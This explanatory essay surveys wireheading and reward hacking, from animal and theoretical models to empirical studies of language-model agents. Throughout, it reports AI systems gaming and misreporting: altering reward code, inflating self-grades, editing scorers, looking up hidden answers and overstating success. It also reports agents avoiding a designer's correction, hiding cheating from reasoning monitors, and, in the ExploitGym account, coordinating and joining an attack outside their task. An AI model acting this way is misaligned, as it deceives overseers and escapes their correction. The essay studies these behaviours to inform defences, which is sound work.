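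Suppose walking home on an injured foot would save a patient 5 units of trouble today but do 20 units of damage that he doesn't foresee. Twenty units of pain would make him rest. But if he could switch the pain off with 1 unit of trouble, he would expect to gain 4 units by switching it off and walking. The pain protects him only if switching it off takes more trouble than the 5 units he saves by walking. He should still be able to override the pain. If the building were on fire and walking were worth 30 units, he should walk despite the damage, and 20 units of pain wouldn't stop him.

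Pain is another inherited proxy for fitness, rather than the ground truth Gwern describes. It can be wrong, as when it continues for years after an injury has healed. Making a signal hard to switch off stops an agent from corrupting it, but the signal can still be inaccurate.

### The delusion box

Rats and patients may choose badly because they don't foresee the consequences. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked what four kinds of ideally intelligent agent would do with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace everything it senses with whatever it likes.

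| Agent | What it wants | What the box offers it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | High reward | A constant maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal | Those observations, without the work |
| Prediction-seeking | To predict what it will observe next | Observations that never surprise it |
| Knowledge-seeking | To learn how the world works | Only what it already put in |

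The agents that seek reward, a goal or correct predictions all use the box, because each judges its success by what it observes. The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting reason to use it, since it can't learn about the world from observations it chose itself.

Ring and Orseau also considered a world that could alter the agent's code. In that world, a reinforcement-learning agent with access to the box behaves as if its only aim were to survive. Its reward is already at the maximum, so all it can do is make sure the reward continues. A clever wireheader would therefore look after itself, unlike a rat that starves at the lever.

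A less extreme agent may have a reason not to tamper with its sensors. Everitt and colleagues point out that if an agent plans with the same camera that determines its reward, tampering with the camera deprives it of information it may need. The agent doesn't have this reason if its reward comes from a separate camera.

### What an agent can learn from false rewards

A reward can also be false without deliberate tampering. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a household robot that discovers its reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. Their theory treats this accident and deliberate wireheading alike, because in both cases the agent reaches a situation where the reward it observes differs from the true one.

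They call their model a corrupt reward Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations S, actions A, possible rewards R between 0 and 1, a rule T for how actions change the situation, a true reward function ṙ, and a corruption function C. In situation s, the agent observes

r̂(s) = C_s(ṙ(s))

C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged where the sensor is accurate. The agent sees only the observed reward r̂, but the designers want it to earn as much true reward ṙ as possible. Its regret is how much less true reward it earns than it could have if it had known everything about its world.

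Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, then for every policy π,

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Both readings could be right. Both could also be wrong, in which case the true rewards are 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. The robot observes the same rewards in either case, so it must behave the same way. If it spends a share x of its time in the shower, its average regret is 1 − x if the readings are right and x if they are wrong. Whatever x is, at least one of these is a half or more. The general proof uses the same argument, pairing each possible world with one in which every true reward r is replaced by 1 − r but the observed rewards are the same.

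The theorem mainly shows that the agent needs some assumption about errors, since nobody thinks that every kind of corruption is equally likely. But some generous assumptions still don't help. Everitt and colleagues show that the robot can still have an average regret of 0.9 when it can go anywhere and stay there, good situations are common, and at most two of ten risky situations give false readings. The same holds for an agent that tries to maximize the true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence about it. The robot learns about the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, so it never gets evidence that the reading is false. More readings there don't help, because the error is the same every time.

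### Checking the reward from somewhere else

The robot could do better if it could learn about the shower from another room. Suppose it knows that at most one of the two rooms gives false readings. If it can check each room's reward only from inside that room, and sees 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, both readings could be right, or either one could be wrong. Now suppose it can check both rooms' rewards from each room, and both times sees 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. If either reading were wrong, both rooms would have to be giving false readings, which it has ruled out, so it can conclude that the shower really is good.

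More generally, if at most q places give false readings and the agent can ask about a situation from more than 2q places, it can learn the situation's true reward by majority vote. With two bad places, it needs five. One place that it knows to be safe, such as the laboratory, is also enough.

Everitt and colleagues think that stories and careful human evaluations in a laboratory could provide such evidence. Stories are useful because an agent can hear about a situation almost anywhere. They add that people combine pleasure and pain with stories, parental judgements and watching what others do. The method assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the evidence. If the laboratory evaluator and the story writers make the same mistake, the majority vote will confirm it. A child has this problem if her parents and relatives all exaggerate how much she should share.

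When an agent can't check its rewards, it can limit how hard it pursues them. A quantiliser explores, then picks at random from all the situations whose observed reward is above some threshold. Suppose one of 1,000 situations falsely shows the maximum reward. Suppose also that at least a tenth of situations are worth 0.9 or more, a twentieth are worth 0.95 or more, and so on. With a threshold of about 0.97, at least 32 situations qualify, so the agent has at most about a 3 per cent chance of picking the false one. Its average regret is at most 0.06, whereas an agent that always chose the situation with the highest observed reward could end up in the false one permanently.

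The protection weakens quickly as errors become more common. If a tenth of all situations give false readings, the same theorem guarantees only that regret will be below about 0.53. The protection also depends on what the agent randomises over. If 99 of 100 actions lead to the shower, an agent that picks actions at random will nearly always end up there, while a quantiliser that picks between the shower and one other good situation will go there half the time. If the shower is the only situation with a high reading, the quantiliser can only choose the shower.

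### Judging the future by the present reward

These remedies help an agent that has bad information about its reward. They don't remove its reason to tamper if a higher observed reward is what it is trying to get. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues examine a change that does remove it, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary reinforcement learner at time k tries to maximise

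Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

where S_t is the situation at a later time t, and Θ_t is whatever reward function it will have by then. It can raise this total by changing Θ_t. Schmidhuber's agent instead maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

so it judges every future situation by the reward function it has now, which no action can change because the agent already has it.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designer wants diamonds, but by mistake the agent starts with a reward of 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and the agent can change its own rewards. An ordinary learner would set the reward for a diamond to 1 and collect everything, for a total of 3. An agent that judges the future with its present reward function would value the same plan at only 2 − 1 = 1. It would value collecting just the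 rocks at 2, so it has no reason to change the reward.

The agent also has a reason to avoid correction. If it meets its designer, who would change its rewards to favour diamonds, it will later collect the diamond and leave the rocks. That outcome scores poorly under its present reward function, so an agent that takes this into account will stay away from the designer and keep collecting rocks.

The agent loses that reason too if it plans as though its present reward function will guide all its future actions, even though the designer may change that function. It then neither avoids the designer nor seeks him out. In the example, it ends up with the right reward and gathers diamonds. However, it won't protect its reward function from accidents, and it may spend an hour moving rocks into the goal area, then have to move them out again after a correction.

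Other agents are designed to treat the designer's corrections as evidence about what he wants. Such an agent would go to him at once to find out. But its incentive to get the information may be so strong that it interrogates him by force, and its conclusions depend heavily on its programmers' assumptions about how people reveal their wishes.

The argument for judging futures by the present reward depends on some less obvious conditions. One is that nobody else responds to the reward function itself. If people cooperate only with agents whose code shows friendly aims, an agent could change its aims to win their trust. Another is that the reward depends on the state of the world, not on which reward function the agent has.

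The most serious remaining problem is that the current reward function may calculate reward from a camera image. The agent could then cover the lens with pictures of diamonds and receive high reward without altering the function. Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs instead. An agent that has covered its own lens presumably knows that the goal area is empty, so it would not be rewarded. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and if the agent sometimes makes observations that reveal whether the diamonds are there. Everitt and colleagues offer these designs because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most attempts to isolate or encrypt its reward. They establish what such agents would have reason to do, but leave practical versions to later work.

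### Why an agent might not want to

The essayist Brian Tomasik (2014) uses similar reasoning to argue that wireheading may be uncommon even without special precautions. He thinks most agents are either too simple to know how to fake their rewards or clever enough to see that doing so would defeat their present aims. A simple agent can still wirehead by accident, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever. If animals often come across a drug, selection will eventually favour individuals that find it less rewarding. Boredom also helps by keeping an animal from exploiting one source of reward until it dies of thirst.

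Tying reward to beliefs gives further protection against manipulation, because an animal has no direct control over what it believes. An animal that feels relief when it believes it has escaped a predator can't get that relief by choosing to believe it has escaped, so it has to actually get away.

A clever agent can decline to manipulate its own reward. Tomasik's example is a person who could enter a machine that would make her believe that she and everyone she loves were happy. Suppose her utility is her own happiness plus half the happiness of each of her two children. The machine would add 5 units to her happiness, but each child would lose 6 because she would no longer look after them. By her present values, entering is worth 5 − 3 − 3 = −1, so she refuses. If someone put her in the machine anyway, she would believe that her children were fine and would not want to leave.

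The argument works for agents that care about something other than the signal and judge a change before making it. A person who cared only about her own happiness would gain 5 units by entering the machine, so she would enter it, and intelligence would only help her find it. How often agents wirehead therefore depends on what they care about, and what trained AI systems care about is a separate question. Tomasik calls his argument speculative and says he has heard of AI systems that did wirehead.

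### Tests on language models

An early test, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), trained a language model on progressively worse forms of reward gaming, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 700. A model without this training never did so in 100,000 attempts.

Tampering becomes much more common when it is easy. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one version, the model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward. When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, its reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

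In another version, the model still graded itself, but the grade did not affect its reward. It overrated its summaries by about 0.55 on average, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. More than half of the exaggeration was ordinary overconfidence, and control of the reward probably explains the rest. The incentive had a smaller effect on film reviews, where answers are clearly right or wrong. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75 per cent of answers right, so a model can manipulate its reward and learn the task at the same time.

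This tampering is very simple, because the researchers asked the model for a number and then used that number as its reward. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested something closer to real work. Agents based on TinyLlama and Qwen were asked to improve a machine-learning system, and they could edit the program that scored it. They tried to change the scoring in 50 per cent of episodes, although nobody had told them to. Where the edits took effect, the reported scores were often well above the true ones.

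Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the scoring program as a tampering attempt, whatever its purpose. Their detectors raised no false alarms in a control group, but the control agents made no edits at all, so the control group didn't test whether the detectors would wrongly flag a harmless edit. The rate was exactly 50 per cent for both models, and each test used two kinds of agent in equal numbers. Perhaps one kind nearly always edited the scoring program and the other almost never did, in which case the rate reflects the mixture of agents more than how often language models tamper. Both models are also weak by current standards.

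The results on defences are clearer. When the researchers calculated scores with a protected copy of the program, no attempt to change the scoring succeeded, but scripted attacks could still cheat by using the test answers during training. Blocking access to those answers without protecting the program left the scoring open to attack. Using both defences stopped every scripted attack. Protecting the scoring made a typical run by the unscripted agents 25 to 31 per cent longer.

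*BenchShield* (2026) states that agents with access to tools routinely tamper with an evaluation's state or read hidden answers, in tests ranging from coding to web browsing. It proposes tracking everything an agent could observe or change before its final score is computed, because even a correct scoring program gives a misleading result if the agent has altered its inputs.

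## How do trained AI systems game the rewards they are given?

An agent can also collect undeserved reward without tampering with the scoring program or its inputs. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, gives the example of a robot that earns a point for each mess it cleans up in an office. If people make 20 messes a day and each takes 6 minutes to clean, the robot earns 20 points in two hours and has six hours left in its working day. It can earn another 45 points in that time if it takes 2 minutes to knock over a bin and 6 to clean up. The office is no cleaner in the evening than it would have been otherwise, and it is dirtier for much of the day. The robot also has a reason to neglect real work, because a paint spill that takes 20 minutes to clean earns 1 point, while knocking over bins and cleaning up after them earns 2.5 points in the same time.

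This reward has the same flaw as one that gives an agent points for each step toward water and deducts none for steps away. The designer could deduct a point for each mess the robot makes, so that knocking over a bin and cleaning up would earn nothing. But the robot could then leave the bins where people will trip over them. If the designer instead rewarded a clean floor at the end of the day, the robot could lock everyone out. Researchers use the term "specification problem" for the difficulty of writing down what one really wants.

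Programs that evolve solutions by mutation and selection also have this problem, with a fitness score in place of the reward. When Karl Sims bred virtual creatures for forward movement, his early attempts produced tall, rigid bodies that fell or somersaulted forward. A body that falls is much easier to find by chance than one that walks. Lehman writes that nearly everyone who works with such programs has seen something similar. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own.

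### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

Skalse and colleagues give a formal definition of when a proxy can go wrong. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The proxy then gives the worse policy a higher score, so an agent that raises its proxy score might move from the better policy to the worse one.

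Their example is a robot that chooses which rooms of a house to clean. The numbers below are the values of the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen |

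These answers assume that the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can also act at random, the proxy in the first row can give a worse policy a higher score. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 0. Cleaning the whole house one day in six, and nothing on other days, has an average true value of 0.5 but an average proxy score of 1/3.

For almost any proxy, we can find two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order. The true reward scores cleaning the kitchen every day the same as cleaning the whole house one day in three, but the proxy scores it no higher than never cleaning. Cleaning the whole house at any frequency between never and one day in three therefore scores lower than cleaning the kitchen on the true reward and higher on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies (those that may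 choose at random), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score.

Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible, or only those that rarely act at random, doesn't help, because both sets still allow small adjustments in every direction. If the agent has a finite list of policies, however, an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out a minor exception. If the robot's only choice is how many times to clean the kitchen, every reward must rise with that number, fall with it or stay the same, so no such proxy exists.

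The result for finite lists guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but a designer still has to find it. On the other hand, a hackable proxy may never cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, since it counts cases in which the proxy undervalues a very good outcome. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward gives no credit for solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes.

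An agent with the correct reward can still go wrong if it plans with a faulty model of the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this failure in the same way, as a case where one policy earns more reward than another in the model but less in reality. Here, even with a finite set of policies, a safe but imperfect model may not exist.

### Would a fixed objective lead to catastrophe?

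Hackability doesn't measure how bad the result of hacking would be. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable agent would usually cause a catastrophe. They assume that the agent knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They also assume that the reward depends only on outcomes and that the designer fixes it before the agent learns about the environment.

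A robot with an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary reward might rearrange the whole world to increase that reward. They define a catastrophe as any result worse than some threshold between these two outcomes. For example, the operator of an electricity grid might reward a coding agent for reducing outages and passing tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because safety systems shut equipment down, so the agent could loosen the safety limits and alter the simulator to hide the danger.

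Their main theorem gives the minimum information that a proxy must contain about the designer's wishes if a capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

I ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ ε)

Here V is the threshold, and ε is a slightly raised estimate of the true reward that results from maximising an arbitrary reward. D measures in bits how different V and ε are:

D(V ‖ ε) = V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))

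The remaining term, p, is a capable agent's greatest chance of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the worlds it might face. If V is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits. A person's judgment of which of two answers is better supplies at most 1 bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion such judgments.

The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. If each good outcome is unlikely to be achievable, the designer has to list many of them so that the agent can probably achieve at least one.

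Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger requirement for a coding agent. They say describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But in their own analysis, D depends on the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which may be far fewer than the number needed to describe one in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking one out takes about 10 bits. The estimate in terabytes would therefore hold only if safe outcomes were extremely rare.

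The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so an agent that learned it was bad to cut off one hospital's power would learn nothing about the hospital next door. A second theorem lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, but they assume that if the agent can't reach one outcome in a group, it can't reach any of the others. This is doubtful for a broad group, such as all the outcomes in which the lights stay on, because an agent could keep the lights on in many ways.

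The paper gives precise conditions for catastrophe but doesn't show that real systems meet them. It also doesn't cover cases where the designer keeps correcting the reward, which Marklund and colleagues consider a promising remedy.

### Proxies in brains, markets and machines

Proxy failure is much older than AI. The rats that chose saccharin were pursuing sweetness, a proxy for nutrition. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to appear more selective and rise in the ratings.

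Evolution, markets and AI developers correct flawed rewards at different speeds. Natural selection may take thousands of generations to change a taste, and a company that relies on a misleading measure may take years to go bankrupt. An AI developer can change a reward in an afternoon, but a training run can make millions of attempts to maximize a flawed reward before anyone notices the flaw.

They also differ in whether the agent understands the proxy. A rat doesn't know that sweetness stands in for energy, whereas an admissions office knows how the ratings work and can set out to raise them. Sims's falling creatures didn't understand their proxy either. Language models are becoming more like the admissions office, because they can increasingly reason about how a test works.

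### What current AI systems do

In experiments from 2018 and 2022 that Skalse and colleagues describe, optimisation at first raised both the proxy and the true reward, but then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. To see why, suppose a reward model scores answers correctly, except that one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score by exploiting a flaw. The other answers' true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a developer always picks the highest-scoring of 10 answers, the average true quality of the chosen answer is 0.90. With 30 answers it is 0.94, but with 1,000 it falls to 0.37, because there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them exploits the flaw.

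Recent reward models still have such flaws. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight openly available ones on pairs of a good answer and a hacked one. Each model preferred the good answer in 68 to 84 per cent of pairs on average, but results on particular tricks were much worse. On hedge stripping, which presumably removes an answer's expressions of doubt, one model chose the good answer only 21 per cent of the time. Size alone didn't solve the problem, since the largest model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of trick.

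The results of reward hacking can be harmless. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained a reward model to favour a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train later models, which strengthened the tendency.

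Cheating by coding agents is more serious because it can make their abilities impossible to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

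| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate.

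Other tests have found cheating in many models. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), nearly every model tried to look up the answers to hard programming problems instead of working them out. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, and some also searched the rest of the file system. They did this mostly on the hardest problems, even though the researchers had closed the usual leaks. The study didn't include GPT models. According to URIBurner's 2026 summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, at least 16 per cent of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people at least eight hours involved cheating.

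Cheating also happens outside tests. Rogero cites a study that searched real conversations between users and coding agents for cases where the agent overstated its success or weakened the checks on its work. Nearly 2 per cent of the conversations contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

The most damaging known case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI ran many agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some tasks were impossible by mistake, and that agents with such tasks usually started the search for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

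Within hours, these agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. METR understands that this would have been enough to pass, but the agents had read the benchmark's paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not implemented this check, but the agents kept looking for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR judged that they did this mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

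METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, though they say these agents are often unreliable. Their account of the motives of the agents under investigation also depends on what those agents wrote in their reasoning. Still, the agents under investigation wrote a great deal about the scorer, and many recognised that the attack was outside their task.

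The agents in METR's time-horizon tests and ExploitGym were not being trained, so cheating could not earn them a training reward. *Coding or Cheating?* interprets the behaviour as a shortcut that models learned in training environments where the answer was available. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports a comparison that gives this some support. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6 per cent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. The comparison covers only one family of models, and the survey warns against combining rates from different tests, because the rates depend on how easy each test is to cheat and on what the researchers count as cheating.

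Models can also neglect important objectives without being trained on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gave leading models text versions of small puzzles in which the visible reward leaves out a hidden safety objective. The models earned high visible reward but did worse on the hidden objective. Some may simply have failed to infer that anything besides the visible reward mattered.

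It is unclear whether cheating becomes more common as models improve. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, with GPT models an exception in one and Claude models in the other. A third study found that more capable models cheated less. There is stronger evidence that the cheating is becoming more sophisticated.

Learning to cheat on tests can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Rogero reports that models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only in conversation could have concluded that the problem was gone.

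### What reduces reward hacking?

The most direct remedy is to make tests harder to exploit. Rogero finds general agreement that this reduces cheating, but agents often look for other ways to cheat. When developers at Qwen blocked some commands that agents had used to find answers on GitHub, the agents tried other commands. Models that don't cheat on standard tasks may also start to cheat on harder versions.

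Such agents are difficult to catch by inspecting only the start and end of their work. Of the 456 runs that *BenchShield* examines, 314 contained reward hacking, and agents typically did legitimate work before they cheated. Developers can also check that every task has a solution, which would have removed the usual starting point of the ExploitGym incident. But they can't always tell whether a weakness in a program is exploitable, so some impossible tasks are likely to remain.

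Another remedy is to combine several sources of reward, for example by taking a majority vote of three reward models. If a hacked answer fools each model 25 per cent of the time, independently, it fools a majority only 16 per cent of the time. But if it fools each model 60 per cent of the time, it fools a majority 65 per cent of the time, so voting makes things worse. In *HARVE*, hedge stripping fooled one model in 79 per cent of pairs and another in 60 per cent, which suggests that this can happen, though results for single models are only indirect evidence about combinations. Training would probably also weaken the protection over time, because it favours answers that fool most of the models at once.

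Developers can instead limit how hard the system optimises, often by stopping training early or by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the example with the flawed reward model, choosing from 30 answers gives better results than choosing from 1 or 1,000. Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, however little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some limit on optimisation together do better than an ignorant agent.

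The theorem doesn't give the right limit. A developer who watches only the proxy can't find it either, because the proxy score keeps rising after the true quality has begun to fall. An independent measure of quality would help, but it takes more resources and may have flaws of its own. A strict limit also prevents the system from finding good solutions its designers would not have thought of.

Telling a model not to cheat has had modest effects. In 2025 tests by METR that Rogero cites, the model reward hacked in 80 per cent of attempts with the original instructions. The rate was the same when METR asked the model not to cheat, and 70 per cent when METR asked it not to reward hack. The rate rose to 95 per cent when METR asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. All the rates are multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests small samples, so the differences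 may be due to chance.

Forbidding cheating during training works somewhat better. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four models on coding tasks where cheating was possible, and all four learned to cheat. Instructions that forbade cheating delayed it and made it less common, but didn't prevent it. Models given these instructions often hid or disguised the cheating in their written reasoning. One model described its own exploits as a way of preventing reward hacking.

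Anthropic had more success with the opposite instruction. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still cheat, which shows developers where their tests are weak, but it is then following instructions. Training is therefore less likely to strengthen a general habit of ignoring what people want. This explanation is plausible, but Rogero writes that researchers do not understand well why the method works. He also cites evidence that the method has gaps, from a study in which common remedies could hide the wider misbehaviour until particular circumstances triggered it. Anthropic recommends the method as one defence among several.

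Developers can also monitor a model's written reasoning, usually with another AI system. This catches many cases of cheating, because the reasoning often includes an explicit plan to fool the test. But if developers penalise the model for writing such plans during training, it can learn to leave them out and continue to cheat.

For this reason, METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's reasoning and had shared incidents found by its monitoring with METR. If a later model appeared to cheat much less, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't settle whether such a model cheats less or hides it better, and that outside investigators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

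## Will training produce AI systems that seek reward or selection itself?

As far as anyone knows, evolution has never produced an animal that pursued fitness itself. A forager can't observe her fitness, and she gets too little feedback in one lifetime to work out what raises it. A language model is better placed to learn about its reward. Its pretraining data includes text about reinforcement learning, and during its own reinforcement learning it gets a score for each of a huge number of attempts at tasks.

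Some of the obstacles that stop a forager are therefore much smaller for such a model. It can often predict from the task or the tests what will earn a high score, and the score usually arrives when the attempt ends. Graders (the programs or models that score its work) make mistakes, but there is no equivalent of mutation, because a developer can copy a model exactly.

Other agents can exploit a model that seeks reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a partly trained version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but anyone who can plant such text can steer a model that tries to please its grader. A model may also be able to manipulate its own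 reward, and it would have more reason to do so if it sought reward.

### What does training select?

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) builds on the behavioural selection model, Alex Mallen's method for predicting what a trained AI will want. The method starts from cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions, such as a tendency to pick up rubbish when it is in view. Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence. A motivation is a pattern that favours whatever actions the AI believes will lead to a particular result. This definition describes how the AI behaves and doesn't require anything inside it that resembles a human desire.

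Suppose a developer trains a coding agent, and the reward for each attempt is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. Mallen draws the causes and effects as a graph, which in simplified form is:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term results

Training strengthens the patterns that produced high-reward actions, so reward leads to influence in deployment, when people use the AI for real work. To predict how strongly training will favour a motive, we find its goal on the graph and ask how much pursuing that goal would increase the motive's influence.

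Suppose a programming task has ten tests. Nine are correct, and the tenth passes only programs that give a wrong answer. An agent that wants only to write the program its developer intended will pass nine, while a reward-seeker will pass all ten because it wants high reward.

A schemer will also pass all ten. It has a goal, such as a distant future full of paperclips, that influence in deployment would help it achieve, and it earns reward during training to keep that influence. An agent with several narrower motives can do equally well if it wants to pass correct tests, pass faulty ones and get high ratings from the reward model. All three kinds of agent get the same score, so the developer can't tell from the score which kind training has produced.

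Training can favour a motive even if the thing the agent wants doesn't cause selection. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file that records its reward. As long as it can raise that number only by passing tests, training favours it as much as an agent that seeks reward. If it learns to edit the log file instead, it loses this advantage, because the edits have no effect on training.

Motives that score equally well may not be equally likely. A language model's behaviour still depends heavily on the text it learned from before reinforcement learning, and training can't reinforce behaviour the model never tries. Some researchers expect schemers because there are many more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward. Others reply that we can't learn much from counting goals unless we know which ones a neural network learns easily. A schemer also has to reason about its distant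 goal, which takes time, and it may mistake a developer's trap for a real chance to seize power.

### One general goal or many narrow ones?

A fitness-seeker wants influence in deployment or something that closely causes it, such as reward. Redwood Research argues that training might favour such motives because one simple goal applies to every task. An agent that wants reward can try to work out what a new task rewards, whereas an agent with narrow motives may have none that apply to the task.

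A schemer has a single goal too, but it must also reason that it should seek reward only while doing so serves that goal. If this condition never changes its behavior in training, the reasoning might gradually disappear, leaving a reward-seeker.

One commenter objected that a general goal may not simplify learning much. A coding agent has to know how to write programs whatever its goal, and this knowledge makes up nearly all of what it learns. Replacing a few rules such as "pass the tests" with "seek reward" barely reduces what it has to learn, and the general goal might be harder to learn than the rules it replaced. This objection is good if training uses only a few kinds of reward, but weaker if the agent keeps meeting unfamiliar tasks where it can work out what will score well but has no suitable habit.

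A toy model makes the competition between reward-seeking and habits explicit. It treats each attempt at a task as either reward-seeking or habitual. The expected reward is

p × s + (1 − p) × h

where p is the probability that the agent reasons about reward, s is its average reward when it does, and h is its average reward when it relies on habits. Training increases p while s is greater than h. But training also improves the agent's habits, and once h catches up with s, reward-seeking has no further advantage.

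Training on more tasks can favour reward-seeking over habits if reward-seeking carries over from one task to another and habits don't. Suppose habits take 50 rounds of training to catch up, and until then each task raises the odds of reward-seeking by 2 per cent per round. With one task, odds that start at 1 to 1,000 reach only about 1 to 370. With seven tasks, the increases multiply together and the final odds are about even. With ten tasks, reward-seeking is favoured by about 20 to 1. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,000,000, it would take 14 tasks to reach even odds.

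In simulations with up to 10,000 tasks, some more alike than others, reward-seeking again needed more tasks to take over when it was rarer at the start. But the simulations assumed that reward-seeking usually scored better at first and carried over at least as well as habits. Nobody has checked these assumptions in real training. The exact number of tasks has little meaning because it depended on an arbitrary choice of scale. Real attempts may also combine habits with thoughts about reward, which the toy model doesn't allow.

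### Does reward make an agent want reward?

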